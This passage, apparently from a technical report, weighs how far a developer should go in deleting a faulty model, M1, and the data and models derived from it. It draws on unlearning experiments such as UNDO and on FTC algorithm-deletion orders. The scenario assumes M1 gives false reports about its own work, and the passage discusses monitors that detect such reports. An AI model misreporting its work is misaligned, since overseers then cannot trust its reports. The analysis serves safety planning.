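At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. If the teacher and student are the same size, running the teacher adds a third, and the range becomes roughly 80 to 107 per cent. The saving in labelling is clearer, because UNDO needed labels for only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, while a filter has to classify all of it.

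UNDO worked less well on a more realistic problem, removing hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge from Google's Gemma-2-2B. It made the knowledge harder to relearn, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained too little, since the repair used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

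For a revert, the experiments suggest that a skill M1 never shows in its outputs will not pass to a student that lacks it. The distillation text in the language experiment still included Korean, but the student copied the predictions of a teacher that no longer showed any knowledge of it. Subliminal learning is a possible exception, because M1 started from M0's weights, while the students in these experiments started from random weights.

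As with the bilingual model, training M0 on clean outputs won't remove a skill that M0 already has but doesn't display. It also won't remove anything M0 has learned from C, so once the developer has trained M0 on bad data, a copy saved before that training is more useful than any later correction.

Lee and colleagues removed knowledge of particular subjects, such as a language or a branch of arithmetic. M1's false reporting is a behavior that spans many subjects, so their result may not apply to it. To test whether it does, the developer could use false reports as the forget set and honest reports on the same tasks as the retain set.

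### How much to delete

Each row of the next table adds to the deletions in the rows above it. Entries marked "inferred" are based on reasoning, and the others on experiments, mostly with small models.

| What the developer deletes | What could still return | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| M1's weights only | Most of M1's gain in mathematics and logic puzzles, through training on its stored text. Some of its faults (inferred). | A teacher that can score M0's new attempts. The chance to examine the fault directly (inferred). |
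| Also traces, answers and other post-training text | Skills that M0 can relearn by RL on M1's tasks. Faults that the stored rewards encourage (inferred). | A cheap substitute for repeating RL. M1's refusals and recorded false reports, which could help train safeguards (inferred). |
| Also reward models, preference labels and generated tasks | A modest general gain from rewritten web pages. M1's preferences, through the pages it selected (inferred). | Tests and environments, including any that check for safe conduct (inferred). |
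| Also pretraining text that M1 rewrote or selected | Skills and faults that other models learned from C and can teach again (inferred). | Better use of scarce web pages, which another generator can mostly restore. Any removal of harmful pages that M1 carried out (inferred). |
| Also models trained on any of this material | Skills that M0 already shows occasionally, through new RL. M1's published text, through new web crawls (inferred). | Products and safety monitors built with M1's help (inferred). |

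Moving from the first row to the second raises the cost most, because without M1's traces the developer has to pay for RL again or find another teacher.

Deleting pretraining text that M1 only paraphrased is harder to justify, since removing its influence from a trained model could mean repeating most of pretraining for little benefit. If M1 selected pages for pretraining, the case for deleting them depends on whether its fault could have affected the selection. A model that gives false reports about its own work might still rate the quality of an encyclopaedia article accurately.

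Deletion can also harm safety in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose a monitor learned from M1's mistakes how to spot false reports. Deleting every model trained on C would delete the monitor too, just as M0 was about to need it. A developer could instead keep the monitor and a sealed sample of M1's outputs, accessible to investigators but not to training programs.

### Deletion orders from the FTC

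The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data. These cases concerned privacy, but the wording of the orders is a useful precedent for deciding how far a rule about M1's outputs should extend.

The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data that an app had collected from Facebook users. The company also had to delete any information or work product, including algorithms and equations, that "originated, in whole or in part," from that data. The order barred it from using or benefiting from the data or any information derived from it.

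Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to FTC (2021), the company turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required three deletions:

- Within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
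- Within 90 days, the numerical descriptions of faces that Everalbum had computed from users' photos without their express consent.
- Within 90 days, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users.

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the models and algorithms.

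The Everalbum order clearly covers a model trained on the photos, even if they were a small part of its data. It doesn't mention a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Suppose Everalbum's face recognition model had labelled a million lawfully obtained photos, and the company had trained another model on the labels. One could argue that the company developed the second model partly with the users' biometric information, or that it used only the labels. The Cambridge Analytica wording covers the second model more naturally, since both the labels and the model originated partly from the data. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) listed the reach of the Everalbum deletion requirement among the questions the settlement left open.

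Neither company litigated this point. Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations, and Cambridge Analytica did not oppose the FTC's motion. A later order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid extended algorithm deletion to third parties, according to the trade article *FTC’s Rite Aid Order*. That matters for a developer that has given M1's data to a contractor or partner.

The FTC may now be less willing to impose such orders on AI companies. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate false product reviews, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. Inside Privacy describes this as the FTC's first action under a White House plan that required it to review all its final orders for undue burdens on AI innovation.

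Applied to synthetic data, "in whole or in part" would be very broad. OpenAI names GPT-5.4 among the models that generated training data for GPT-5.5, so under such a rule, withdrawing GPT-5.4 would mean deleting GPT-5.5 too. A developer that wants a narrower rule would have to set a limit in advance, perhaps based on how much of M1's data a model trained on or what kind of data it was. A developer could also copy an exception in the Everalbum order, which let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and delete it once the obligation ended.
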